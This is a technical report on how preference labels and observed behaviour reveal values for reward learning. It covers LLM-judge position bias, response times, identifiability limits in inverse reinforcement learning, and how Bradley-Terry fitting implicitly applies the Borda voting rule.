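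The receiver can remove one default by asking about each pair in both orders. If a reviewer chooses response A 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the log odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, is the effect of the value gap, and half their difference, 0.49, is the effect of coming first. This works only for defaults that depend on position. Swapping the order doesn't remove the effect of a confident tone or a neat list, because those move with the response. The 0.90 is also still attention multiplied by value.

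When language models act as reviewers, the order of the options can change their verdicts. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open models with randomness turned off. Repeating 100 comparisons changed no verdicts, so the repeats added no information. Swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the model. In a larger test with reference answers, the models' first verdicts were right 60–69% of the time when swapping the order didn't change the verdict, and 47–51% of the time when it did, which is close to chance.

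Some models have much stronger defaults than others. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of summaries in which the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. The model picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such comparisons and favored the second summary by 68 to 38. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position has the most influence when responses are close in quality. Xing's formula predicts this, since the default determines the verdict when the gap is small. It also predicts that position will have as much influence when the gap is large but the judge fails to detect it.

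### Half the attention, a quarter of the information

Labels become less informative as attention falls, and the loss is faster than one might expect. The table again assumes a receiver that assigns equal probability to a gap of 1 in either direction, with no default.

| Attention | Reviewer picks the better response | Entropy of the label | Information about which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1 bit | 0.16 bits |
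| 0.5 | 62% | 1 bit | 0.044 bits |
| 0.1 | 52% | 1 bit | 0.0018 bits |
| 0 | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Entropy stays at its maximum throughout, while the information falls roughly with the square of attention. Halving attention halves how far a given gap moves the choice probability from 50%, but the randomness in each label stays about the same, so detecting the shift takes about four times as many labels. In Xing's exact version, the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a label lets us estimate the gap, is $b^2P(1-P)$, which is at most $b^2/4$.

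Xing turns this into a minimum number of labels. Suppose the receiver knows that the gap between two responses is $d$, knows $b$, and only needs to find out which response is better. The two possibilities predict slightly different label frequencies. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is $bd\tanh(bd/2)$ per label, which is at most $(bd)^2/2$, and $n$ independent labels give $n$ times as much. To be wrong no more than a fraction $a$ of the time, the receiver needs a total of at least $2(1-2a)^2$. So

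$$n \geq \frac{4(1-2a)^2}{b^2d^2}.$$

With an error rate of 5%, an attention of 1 and a gap of 0.1, the minimum is 324 labels. Lowering the attention to 0.5 raises the minimum to 1,296. The best test in this situation is to count the votes, which takes more than the minimum, about 1,080 labels in the first case and 4,330 in the second. A similar limit applies even when each question depends on the answers so far.

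In the ibuprofen example, a reviewer who checks the dose properly, with an attention of 1, picks the safe answer 98% of the time. It takes the combined votes of about 270 hurried reviewers to reach 95%. If the dangerous answer also looks more professional, with a default of 0.3 in its favor, only 47.5% of hurried reviewers choose the safe one, and more labels make the receiver more confident in the wrong answer. When differences are hidden, it makes sense for a sender to pay for a few careful checks before buying more votes.

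### What response times can add

Another measurement taken with the label might help separate value from attention. To test this, Xing reanalyzed an experiment from *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* (Tavares, Perona and Rangel, 2017). The 25 participants looked at two tilted lines and chose the one closer to a target angle, with no time limit. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap in every trial.

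Over 31,854 trials, a choice carried 0.33 bits about which line was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The second number is tiny mainly because the design was symmetric, so a large gap was as likely to favor the left line as the right. A response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, far more than the choice did, but only about 2% of the roughly 1.75 bits of uncertainty across the four possible sizes. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the lines were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

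Participants in the experiment also differed widely. The same gap moved one participant's log odds six times as much as another's, which for small gaps means up to 36 times as much information per label. Xing notes that eyesight, effort and attention all contribute to this difference. Looking at one line for an extra second went with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as a full step in the true gap. Looking longer must cause some of this increase, because in a second experiment Tavares and colleagues arranged the display so that people looked longer at one line, and their choices shifted toward it. People may also look longer at whatever they are about to choose.

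Response times are informative because people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, describes a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that drifts toward the better option at a speed equal to the value gap $d$. The person answers when the total reaches a threshold $k$ on either side, and a hurried person has a low threshold. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a version in which the log odds of choosing the better option are $2kd$. If the two choices count as +1 and −1, the average choice divided by the average time is $d/k$. Multiplying this ratio by the log odds gives $2d^2$, so the threshold cancels and the receiver can work out the gap.

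For example, a hurried reviewer with a threshold of 0.5 and a gap of 1 chooses the better response 73% of the time, and so does a careful reviewer with a threshold of 1 and a gap of 0.5. Their labels look the same, but the hurried reviewer takes an average of 0.23 of the model's time units and the careful one takes 0.92. Response times help most when preferences are strong. At a threshold of 1, gaps of 3 and 5 both produce nearly unanimous labels, but the average time is 0.33 for a gap of 3 and 0.20 for a gap of 5.

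Response times reduce the need to guess how the noise in choices is distributed, a guess that otherwise affects how large a gap between two options the receiver infers from a given majority. *Time will tell* (2018) shows that response times can reveal preferences without any assumption about that distribution, as long as stronger preferences lead to faster choices.

Xing suggests that response times could distinguish a near-tie from a large gap that the reviewer failed to resolve. That seems right when the reviewer was rushing, but it is more doubtful for the wrong ibuprofen dose. If the reviewer never notices the error, no evidence builds up for the safe answer, and in the drift-diffusion model the decision takes as long as it would for two equally good answers. The experiment can't settle this because both lines were in plain view.

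It was also a perceptual task, and judging angles is very different from judging values. There is some evidence from choices that do involve values. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) found that response times improved predictions of how people choose between money now and more money later. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) show that response times can recover the average strength of preference in a group of anonymous reviewers who give one label each, provided that everyone has the same threshold.

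The evidence that response times reveal the strength of a preference is much weaker for comparisons of AI responses. Echenique and colleagues point out that standard preference datasets don't record response times. MultiPref does, but when *ResponseRank* used them to estimate how strong each preference was, they didn't help. MultiPref's reviewers also had to rate and justify their choices, which may have made the times less informative. Much of the response time is also spent reading. In the mouse-tracking study, de Langis and colleagues found that people who disagreed with each other read only about 7% more slowly than people who agreed.

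Agreement among reviewers was a better measure of preference strength. In *ResponseRank*, using it raised a reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a separate test, by 3 percentage points. But agreement comes from collecting more labels on the same pair, so it can't distinguish a close pair from a hidden difference among reviewers.

When the reviewer is a language model, its internal activity may provide similar information to response times. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activity recorded just before the verdict to predict whether swapping the order of the two options would change the verdict. Given one pair whose verdict flipped and one whose verdict didn't, the classifier rated the first as more likely to flip 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. This method requires access to the model's internals, so a receiver that pays to use another company's model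 as a judge would have to run each comparison in both orders instead.

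## What stays undetermined with unlimited data

Even with unlimited labels from reviewers who choose exactly as the receiver assumes, many different reward functions can fit the labels perfectly. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would be enough to determine it. An invariance is a change to the reward function that leaves the data exactly the same. Some invariances never affect the receiver, but others cause problems once it uses the reward function in a new setting.

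### Constants, scale and order

Reviewers normally compare responses to the same prompt, so Bradley-Terry labels determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an added constant, which can differ between prompts. Adding 10 to the reward for every answer about headaches and subtracting 50 for every answer about tax would change neither the labels nor the trained policy. But if the receiving organization also used the rewards to pick out poor answers for human review, it might pick every tax answer and no headache answers.

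Missing comparisons have a similar effect within a single prompt. If reviewers compare answer A with B and answer C with D, but never compare answers across the two pairs, the receiver can't tell whether A is better than C. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, comparisons identify differences in reward only among the responses they cover.

If the reviewers' noise level is unknown, their preferences don't determine the scale of the rewards. Reviewers with ordinary Bradley-Terry noise and a reward gap of 1 between two answers pick the better one 73% of the time, and so do reviewers with a gap of 5 who are five times as noisy. Low attention has the same effect on individual pairs. An error in the overall scale does little harm, because doubling every reward affects training in the same way as halving the penalty for moving away from the base model ($1/\beta$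 here), and the receiver has to choose that penalty anyway. Noise that differs between topics is more of a problem. If reviewers are twice as noisy about medicine as about grammar, the medical rewards come out half as large as they should be relative to the grammar rewards, and no single $\beta$ corrects both.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the noise differ from one response to the next. It proves that comparisons then can't detect a constant added to every reward, or a common factor multiplying all the rewards and noise levels. It resolves this by adding judgments of each response on its own against two fixed thresholds. Suppose the receiver sets "acceptable" at 0 and "good" at 1, and 84% of reviewers call an answer acceptable while 50% call it good. If the judgments follow a bell curve, the answer has an average reward of 1 and a noise level of 1.

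Without noise, labels determine only the order of the answers. If every reviewer prefers the thorough headache answer to the cautious one and the cautious one to the brief one, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit the labels, but so do 100, 1 and 0. With the base model from the earlier example and $\beta = 1$, the first set of rewards produces a model that gives the thorough answer 53% of the time, and the second produces one that gives it practically always.

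### Inferring rewards from behavior

Organizations also reveal what they want through what they do. A receiver could study how the sender's staff handle medical questions and try to infer what reward function would make their behavior sensible. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and produces behavior.

Stuart Russell observed in 1998 that this problem has no unique solution. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that if every action earns the same reward, every way of behaving is optimal, so any data fit a person who wants nothing in particular. The receiver could also fit the data by assigning any positive reward to whatever the person did and zero to everything else. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell described all the reward functions that fit an optimal policy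 in a simple setting, and proposed choosing the one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the most. This gives a definite answer, but the data contain no evidence that the person's values meet that criterion.

People can value an action for its own sake or for what it leads to. If the staff always ask about allergies before they discuss doses, they may value the question itself, or only the safer advice that follows.

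Researchers make this precise with a Markov decision process. In each state $s$, such as the conversation so far, an agent takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with some probability, and the agent receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximize the discounted total.

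### Changes that the data cannot detect

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward function go undetected with each kind of data.

Potential shaping gives a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ can take any value in each state, except that it must be zero in states that end the task. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, and $\Phi$ is 10 in the state "dose checked" and zero elsewhere. An assistant gains 9 when it checks the dose and loses 10 when it moves on one step later. Discounted to the time of the check, that loss is 9, so the two cancel and the potential doesn't make checking more attractive. But if a receiver trains on the same rewards with $\gamma = 0.5$, the discounted loss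 is only 5, so the assistant gets a net bonus of 4 for checking doses, even when there is no reason to.

Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. If an action is a fair coin flip that gives a reward of 4 for heads and 0 for tails, redistribution could change the rewards to 2 and 2, or to −100 and 104. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution because $s'$ stands for the next state.

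A zero-preserving monotone transformation keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero, but can change the size of every other reward. Rewards of −1, 0, 2 and 3 could become −50, 0, 1 and 1,000. The mildest such transformation multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

Finally, rewards are completely undetermined for steps that cannot occur in the environment, and sometimes for possible steps that the agent cannot reach from any starting state.

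In the table, a trajectory is a complete record of states and actions from a starting state, and a fragment is any finite, possibly empty, part of one. "Equal-start shaping" is potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state. Noisy comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, applied to total discounted reward with a known noise level. Noisy behavior follows either of two standard models in which people choose better actions more often. A lottery is a set of possible trajectories with a probability for each.

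| Data source | What remains undetermined | Safe uses in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behavior, including every equally good action | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state | Finding the best behavior |
| Noisy behavior | Potential shaping and redistribution | Finding the best behavior |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling and the rewards of impossible steps; at most zero-preserving monotone transformations and the rewards of impossible steps | Choosing between courses of action with certain results |
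| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least equal-start shaping, positive scaling and the rewards of unreachable steps (the full list is unknown) | Choosing between courses of action with certain results |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards of impossible steps | Finding the best behavior, including under risk |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Equal-start shaping and the rewards of unreachable steps | Finding the best behavior from the starting states, including under risk |
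| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Equal-start shaping, positive scaling and the rewards of unreachable steps | Finding the best behavior from the starting states, including under risk |

For noiseless comparisons of fragments, what stays undetermined lies between the two bounds and depends on the environment. For each bound, Skalse and colleagues give an environment that reaches it.

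Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how large the gap between two results is. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this matters. A safe action has a reward of 0, and a risky one has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The risky action is better because its average reward is 0.5. If the win were only 9, the average would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. Yet a reviewer who compares results without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases. One choice between the gamble and the safe action would distinguish the two cases.

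Noisy comparisons of fragments leave the least about the reward undetermined, because they include comparisons between a single step and nothing happening, which fix the zero point. Ordinary preference labels don't include such comparisons. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, the results for noisy comparisons also depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Someone who knows only that reviewers sometimes make mistakes cannot rely on these results.

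### When the environment changes

Everything in the table assumes that the receiver uses the reward function in the sender's environment. Suppose a medical assistant can answer a question at once or ask a follow-up question first. Some users reply to the follow-up and others leave. Two possible senders have different values:

| | Sender who minds losing users | Sender who does not |
|---|---|---|
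| Assistant answers at once | 1 | 1 |
| Assistant asks, user replies | 5 | 2 |
| Assistant asks, user leaves | −10 | 2 |
| Average value of asking when 80% reply | 2 | 2 |
| Average value of asking when 50% reply | −2.5 | 2 |

80% of the sender's own users reply. Asking is then worth 2 to either sender and answering at once is worth 1, so the best policy is to ask. If the senders choose noisily, with log odds equal to the difference in value, each asks 73% of the time. A receiver can't tell them apart by their behavior, however long it watches.

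The receiver's users are less patient, and only half of them reply when the assistant asks a question. If the sender minds losing users, the assistant should now answer at once, since asking is worth −2.5. If the sender doesn't mind, the assistant should still ask. A receiver that picks the second reward function when the sender holds the first will therefore have an assistant that asks and loses half of its users.

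The same problem arises with other numbers. If $x$ is the reward when the user replies and $y$ the reward when the user leaves, the signal determines only that $0.8x + 0.2y = 2$. The value of asking among the receiver's users is then $5 - 1.5x$, which can be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that whenever an action has different outcome probabilities in the two environments, its average reward in the new one can be anything, even though the data from the old one stay the same. The proof applies to any data that depend only on the long-run values of actions, including data from optimal and noisy behavior.

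The theorem requires rewards that depend on what happens after the action. If the receiver assumed that rewards depend only on the current state and action, redistribution would be impossible. But that assumption would rule out the sender who minds losing users, unless the receiver treated "the user has left" as a state with its own reward. Even then, potential shaping could hide how bad that state is.

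It would help much more if reviewers compared transcripts that showed what the user did next. The sender who minds losing users would rate the transcript with a user reply 15 points higher, and the other sender would have no preference. Labels on the assistant's message alone can't show this difference.

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless for single answers but can be harmful when a model holds whole conversations. Knox and colleagues show this for tasks that can end at different times. Suppose each turn of a conversation has a reward of −1 because the user's time is valuable. A two-turn conversation totals −2 and a five-turn conversation totals −5, so the model should be brief. Comparisons between stretches of equal length fit just as well if every turn has a reward of +1, but then the totals are 2 and 5, and the model should keep the user talking. Summed-reward labels also carry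 no information about the discount rate when each segment is a single step, which Knox and colleagues say is how the best-known language model applications have worked. A receiver that turns a reward model for single answers into one for long tasks therefore has to supply both the constant and the discount rate itself.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues also argue that a receiver rarely needs the exact reward function. It needs one that leads to the right behavior in its own application, so ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data would lead to the same result. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes the same approach, first working out which reward functions give the same comparisons and then which guarantees hold for all of them.

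This answer works well for a receiver that handles much the same questions for much the same users. The receiver can ignore the constant for each prompt, and potential shaping is harmless as long as the discount rate stays the same. The answer is weaker when circumstances change, and guiding behavior in new circumstances is usually the main reason to have a reward function. In an unchanged environment, the receiver could often copy the sender's behavior instead, although a reward function can still help it avoid the sender's random mistakes. Organizations that share values usually have different products and users, so the receiver should expect to need more than the best behavior in the sender's environment.

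### Learning from several environments

More evidence of the right kind can remove much of this ambiguity. Suppose the receiver also sees how the sender behaves when only half the users reply. The sender who minds losing users now asks about 3% of the time, and the other still asks 73% of the time. For the first sender, the receiver has two equations, $0.8x + 0.2y = 2$ and $0.5x + 0.5y = -2.5$, with the single solution $x = 5$ and $y = -10$. (This takes the value of answering at once as 1, because behavior reveals only differences.)

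Cao and colleagues give a general version for rewards that depend only on the state and action. They assume an expert who chooses noisily in a known way and takes every action sometimes. Any reward function that explains the expert's policy $\pi$ must have the form

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here $\lambda$ is the noise level, $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and $v(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. The policy does not restrict $v$, so one number per state stays undetermined. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 rewards to find, but the policy contains only 300 independent numbers.

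A second expert with the same rewards but a different environment or discount rate gives a second equation for every $r(s,a)$. If the two situations differ enough, the rewards are identifiable up to a single constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether they do. The test subtracts one set of equations from the other, which leaves a linear system with two unknown values per state. The rewards are identifiable up to a constant exactly when the system's rank (its number of independent equations) is one less than its number of unknowns.

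The researchers tried this on a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves. One expert's moves were random 40% of the time and the other's 20% of the time, but both valued the squares and moves the same. From the two policies, the researchers recovered the rewards up to a constant. They could also recover them from two experts in the same grid who had different discount rates. In real data, the receiver has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors in those estimates can make the test misleading.

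Some rewards can't be identified from the behavior of any number of experts. Suppose the sender prefers flu season to summer for reasons unrelated to its assistant. Nothing the assistant does affects the season, so the preference never affects the assistant's behavior. Rolland and colleagues prove that rewards are never fully identifiable when the environment contains a variable like the season, whose next value depends only on its current one. This ambiguity is often harmless because the assistant can't influence the variable. In a 400-state grid with changing wind, the researchers failed to recover the true rewards from four experts, as the theorem predicts, but the rewards they recovered still gave the best policy under a new pattern of wind.

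A receiver can also narrow the possibilities by assuming that only certain features matter. Rolland and colleagues did this in a model of a company deciding how much to invest. The general test failed, with a rank of 552 where 799 was needed. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they could recover it exactly. This works only if the list of features is complete. If the sender also cared about layoffs, the receiver would attribute that concern to a feature on the list.

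The choice of environments matters as well as the number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features in different layouts. Teaching in one produced a reward function that worked in both, but even unlimited teaching in the other would not have done so. A receiver that can put the expert in any environment doesn't need many. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a method for which the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that chooses each new environment to be as informative as possible. It needs far fewer demonstrations than passive selection, but this has been shown only in small artificial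 environments with rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

A sender can't easily move its staff or its assistant into dozens of different markets. If the receiver knows to ask, the sender can more easily say what it would want in a hypothetical market, such as one where half of its users leave after a follow-up question.

### Values or mistakes?

Everything so far assumes that the receiver knows how the sender's choices depend on its values. Without that knowledge, observing the sender in more environments doesn't necessarily help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the person's values into behavior and includes any biases. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function.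 A reviewer who keeps choosing thorough answers might like them, or might dislike them and consistently choose against their own preferences.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this doesn't work, at least if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the explanation in a reasonable programming language. Three absurd explanations are always among the simplest:

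| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Does the same thing whatever the person wants | Zero for everything |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Rewards exactly what the person does |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Penalizes exactly what the person does |

Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives an explanation of about the same complexity, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether someone loves or hates what they choose. For any policy the receiver adopts, some reward function that fits the data would make that policy's shortfall at least half the largest possible shortfall.

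Armstrong and Mindermann go on to argue that a sensible account of a person's values and biases is more complex than the absurd ones. They don't prove this, but they point out that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what is rational. One bias they discuss is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as part of a social security number, affects how much people will pay. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

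They conclude that the receiver needs what they call normative assumptions, which are about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake. It can't learn these from behavior alone. Some are easy to supply. A sender can tell the receiver that its reviewers are trying to pick the better answer, which rules out the reversed explanation. It is harder to say which of the reviewers' habits are errors. If reviewers favor long answers, they may value the detail or may be mistaking length for quality, and they may not know which.

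### What people judge when they compare steps

A receiver also has to decide which feature of a piece of behavior people are judging. Most methods assume that it is the summed reward within the segment they see. Knox and colleagues propose regret instead, meaning how far the actions in the segment fall short of the best available ones. When actions have certain results, this is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(\text{summed reward} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big),$$

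where $V^*(s)$ is the most the agent can still achieve from state $s$.

One of their examples compares two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −1. The first clip has the higher summed reward, 0 to −1, so Bradley-Terry predicts that 73% of people will prefer it. Regret favors the second clip, which most people would surely choose. The first driver started out safe and then made a crash unavoidable, for a regret of 100, while the second driver did as well as possible and has no regret.

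If people judge by regret, the receiver can recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, even from noiseless labels. Knox and colleagues prove this for unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments. They also collected preferences from people online in a simple delivery game, and regret predicted those preferences better than summed reward did. Rewards learned with the regret model led to behavior that better matched people's preferences.

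A delivery game is a favorable test of the regret model because people can see the best route. The model assumes that reviewers can recognize a good decision, which is much less likely for a treatment plan or a long piece of code. Reviewers may also judge decisions by their results. Under the regret model, people should dislike the purchase of a lottery ticket even if it wins, but many will presumably like the winning ticket.

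The choice between the two models makes no difference for ordinary comparisons of complete answers, because the models give the same predictions when both segments start in the same state, have deterministic outcomes and run to the end of the task. The choice matters when reviewers judge part of an unfinished task, as they might with an AI agent that works for hours.

### Impatience

The standard theory assumes exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. Psychological research suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which the first step of delay matters much more than later ones. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difference with a gym example. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying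 the benefits 30, and going home 0. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $1/(1+t)$.

At the start, the full plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, which is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so they would rather go home. What they do depends on how they handle this conflict:

| Type of person | Behavior |
|---|---|
| Resolute: sticks to the original plan | Buys the membership and exercises |
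| Naive: does not foresee the change of mind | Buys the membership and goes home |
| Sophisticated: foresees the change of mind | Goes home without buying |

All three have the same values, but a receiver that watched the naive person and assumed exponential discounting would have to conclude that that person doesn't mind paying for a gym they never use.

The ambiguity can remain even when the receiver knows exactly how the person discounts and which type they are. Skalse and Abate study noisy versions of the three types in environments where every run ends within a fixed number of steps. Suppose the receiver wants a model that pursues the person's values with ordinary exponential discounting. Unless the model's discount rate matches the person's discount over the first step, in nearly every such environment each reward function has a counterpart that produces the same observed behavior but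 a different best policy for the model. In the gym example, the first step halves a reward, so this ambiguity arises for any discount rate other than 0.5. A receiver therefore can't rely on watching impatient people to learn what a patient assistant should do for them.

The invariances also affect which errors about the chooser can mislead a receiver. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that when data can't distinguish rewards that differ only by redistribution, they can mislead a receiver that is wrong about the environment's transition probabilities. When data can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, they can mislead a receiver that is wrong about the discount rate. Behavior that follows the usual noisy models can't distinguish rewards in either case, so either error can mislead the receiver.

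Skalse and Abate worked out how far people can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward function becomes faulty, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that even very mild departures can cause very large errors. These are worst cases, and a typical error may be much smaller. But the receiver can't tell from the behavior alone whether its case is typical or bad, so it makes sense to test the inferred reward function on new situations and ask the sender about the results.

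## How a reward model combines conflicting preferences

So far this report has mostly treated the sender as having a single set of values, even when its reviewers expressed them noisily. People in real organizations disagree, but a reward model gives each response only one score, so fitting it settles their disagreements. A lab might normally settle them by taking a vote, looking for a compromise or asking someone senior to decide, but the labels don't show which of these it would choose. The method instead depends on the receiver's training objective, and the usual objective implicitly applies the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule.

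### Bradley-Terry as a voting rule

Suppose five reviewers at the medical lab compare the three headache answers. Three care most about completeness, so they rank the thorough answer first, the cautious one second and the brief one last. The other two worry that detailed dosing advice encourages people to treat themselves, so they rank the cautious answer first, the brief one second and the thorough one last. Every reviewer judges every pair, and nobody makes a mistake.

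| Answer | Preferred to thorough | Preferred to cautious | Preferred to brief | Average win rate | Fitted reward | Majorities won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 | 2 |
| Cautious | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 | 1 |
| Brief | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The thorough answer beats each of the others by three votes to two, yet the cautious answer gets the highest reward. The fitted rewards imply that 58% of reviewers prefer the cautious answer to the thorough one, but only 40% do. With the base model from the earlier example and $\beta = 1$, the trained model would give the cautious answer 54% of the time, the thorough answer 27% and the brief answer 19%.

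The fitted reward model ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a reviewer prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. This result holds exactly when the receiver has unlimited labels, draws both responses in each comparison at random from the same pool, and can set each response's reward independently.

The proof is short. Write $\sigma(d)$ for the Bradley-Terry probability at a reward gap of $d$. Take a response $y$ and an alternative $z$, and suppose a share $P$ of reviewers prefers $y$. As before, each vote for $y$ adds a penalty of $\log(1+e^{-d})$, and each vote for $z$ adds $\log(1+e^{d})$. If the receiver raises $r(y)$ slightly, the average penalty changes at a rate of $\sigma(d) - P$, the predicted share minus the actual one. At the best fit these rates must average to zero for every response, because otherwise a small change to its reward would reduce the penalty.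 So

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big].$$

The fit therefore gets every response's average win rate right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. If $y$ has a higher reward than $y'$, its predicted win rate is higher against every $z$, so its Borda score must be higher too. (A response drawn against itself counts as half a win.)

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in a 1929 paper on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and Daniels and Jech later restated it. All of them assumed the preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model. Anderson and colleagues gave the ranking result in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied it to RLHF.

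Borda's rule favors responses that many people find acceptable. The cautious answer wins because no reviewer ranks it last, while two of the five rank the thorough answer last. Critics of the rule complain that it favors bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A lab may want this kind of compromise for medical advice, but probably not for short stories.

### Taking the majority first

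If the receiver keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, as many developers do, a response's average win rate becomes the share of its comparisons that it wins by majority. On this panel, the thorough answer wins both of its comparisons, the cautious answer wins one and the brief answer wins none. Ranking responses by this share is the Copeland rule, which A. H. Copeland described in 1951, and it puts the thorough answer first.

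When no label contradicts the others, a larger reward gap always fits the labels better, so no finite rewards fit best. The usual remedy is a small penalty on large rewards. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the ranking result still holds with this penalty. Each response's actual win rate then equals its predicted win rate plus a constant times its reward, and that sum still rises with the reward. But the size of the gaps depends on the receiver's penalty, since the reviewers' margins have been lost.

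The same five people's preferences can thus push a receiver toward caution or thoroughness, depending on a data-processing step the sender may not know about. Neither outcome is a mistake. The Copeland rule follows majorities but treats a three-to-two vote like a unanimous one. Borda's rule takes the margins into account, but its result depends on which other answers are on the list.

### How the list of candidates changes the message

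If the reviewers had compared only the thorough and cautious answers, the thorough one would have received the higher reward. It loses because they also compared both with the brief answer. All of them preferred the cautious answer to the brief one, but only a narrow majority preferred the thorough answer to the brief one. Nobody wants the model to give the brief answer, but including it changes which of the other two gets the higher reward.

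Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Suppose the receiver samples candidates from its own model, and the list now contains three paraphrases of the cautious answer. The reviewers think all four versions are equally good.

| Answer | Average win rate, 3 candidates | Reward, 3 candidates | Average win rate, 6 candidates | Reward, 6 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 60% | 1.24 | 60% | 2.50 |
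| Cautious (each version) | 70% | 1.55 | 58% | 2.43 |
| Brief | 20% | 0 | 8% | 0 |

The thorough answer now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. The cautious answer has lost its lead because most of its comparisons are ties with copies of itself, and it is compared with the brief answer less often.

Language models make this likely, because their answers to a prompt tend to repeat a few ideas in different words. The number of paraphrases reflects the model that wrote them more than what the reviewers want. Procaccia and colleagues therefore propose requiring that when someone adds a response similar enough to an existing one, the two get nearly the same reward and all the other rewards barely change. They prove that the standard fit fails this requirement.

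Their repair gives each response a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. The fit then multiplies the penalty for each pair by the weights of both responses. In one of their examples, the space is a unit square with candidates at three corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). The candidates' weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of (1,1) at (0.9,1) reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the original's 0.375, and the other two weights hardly change.

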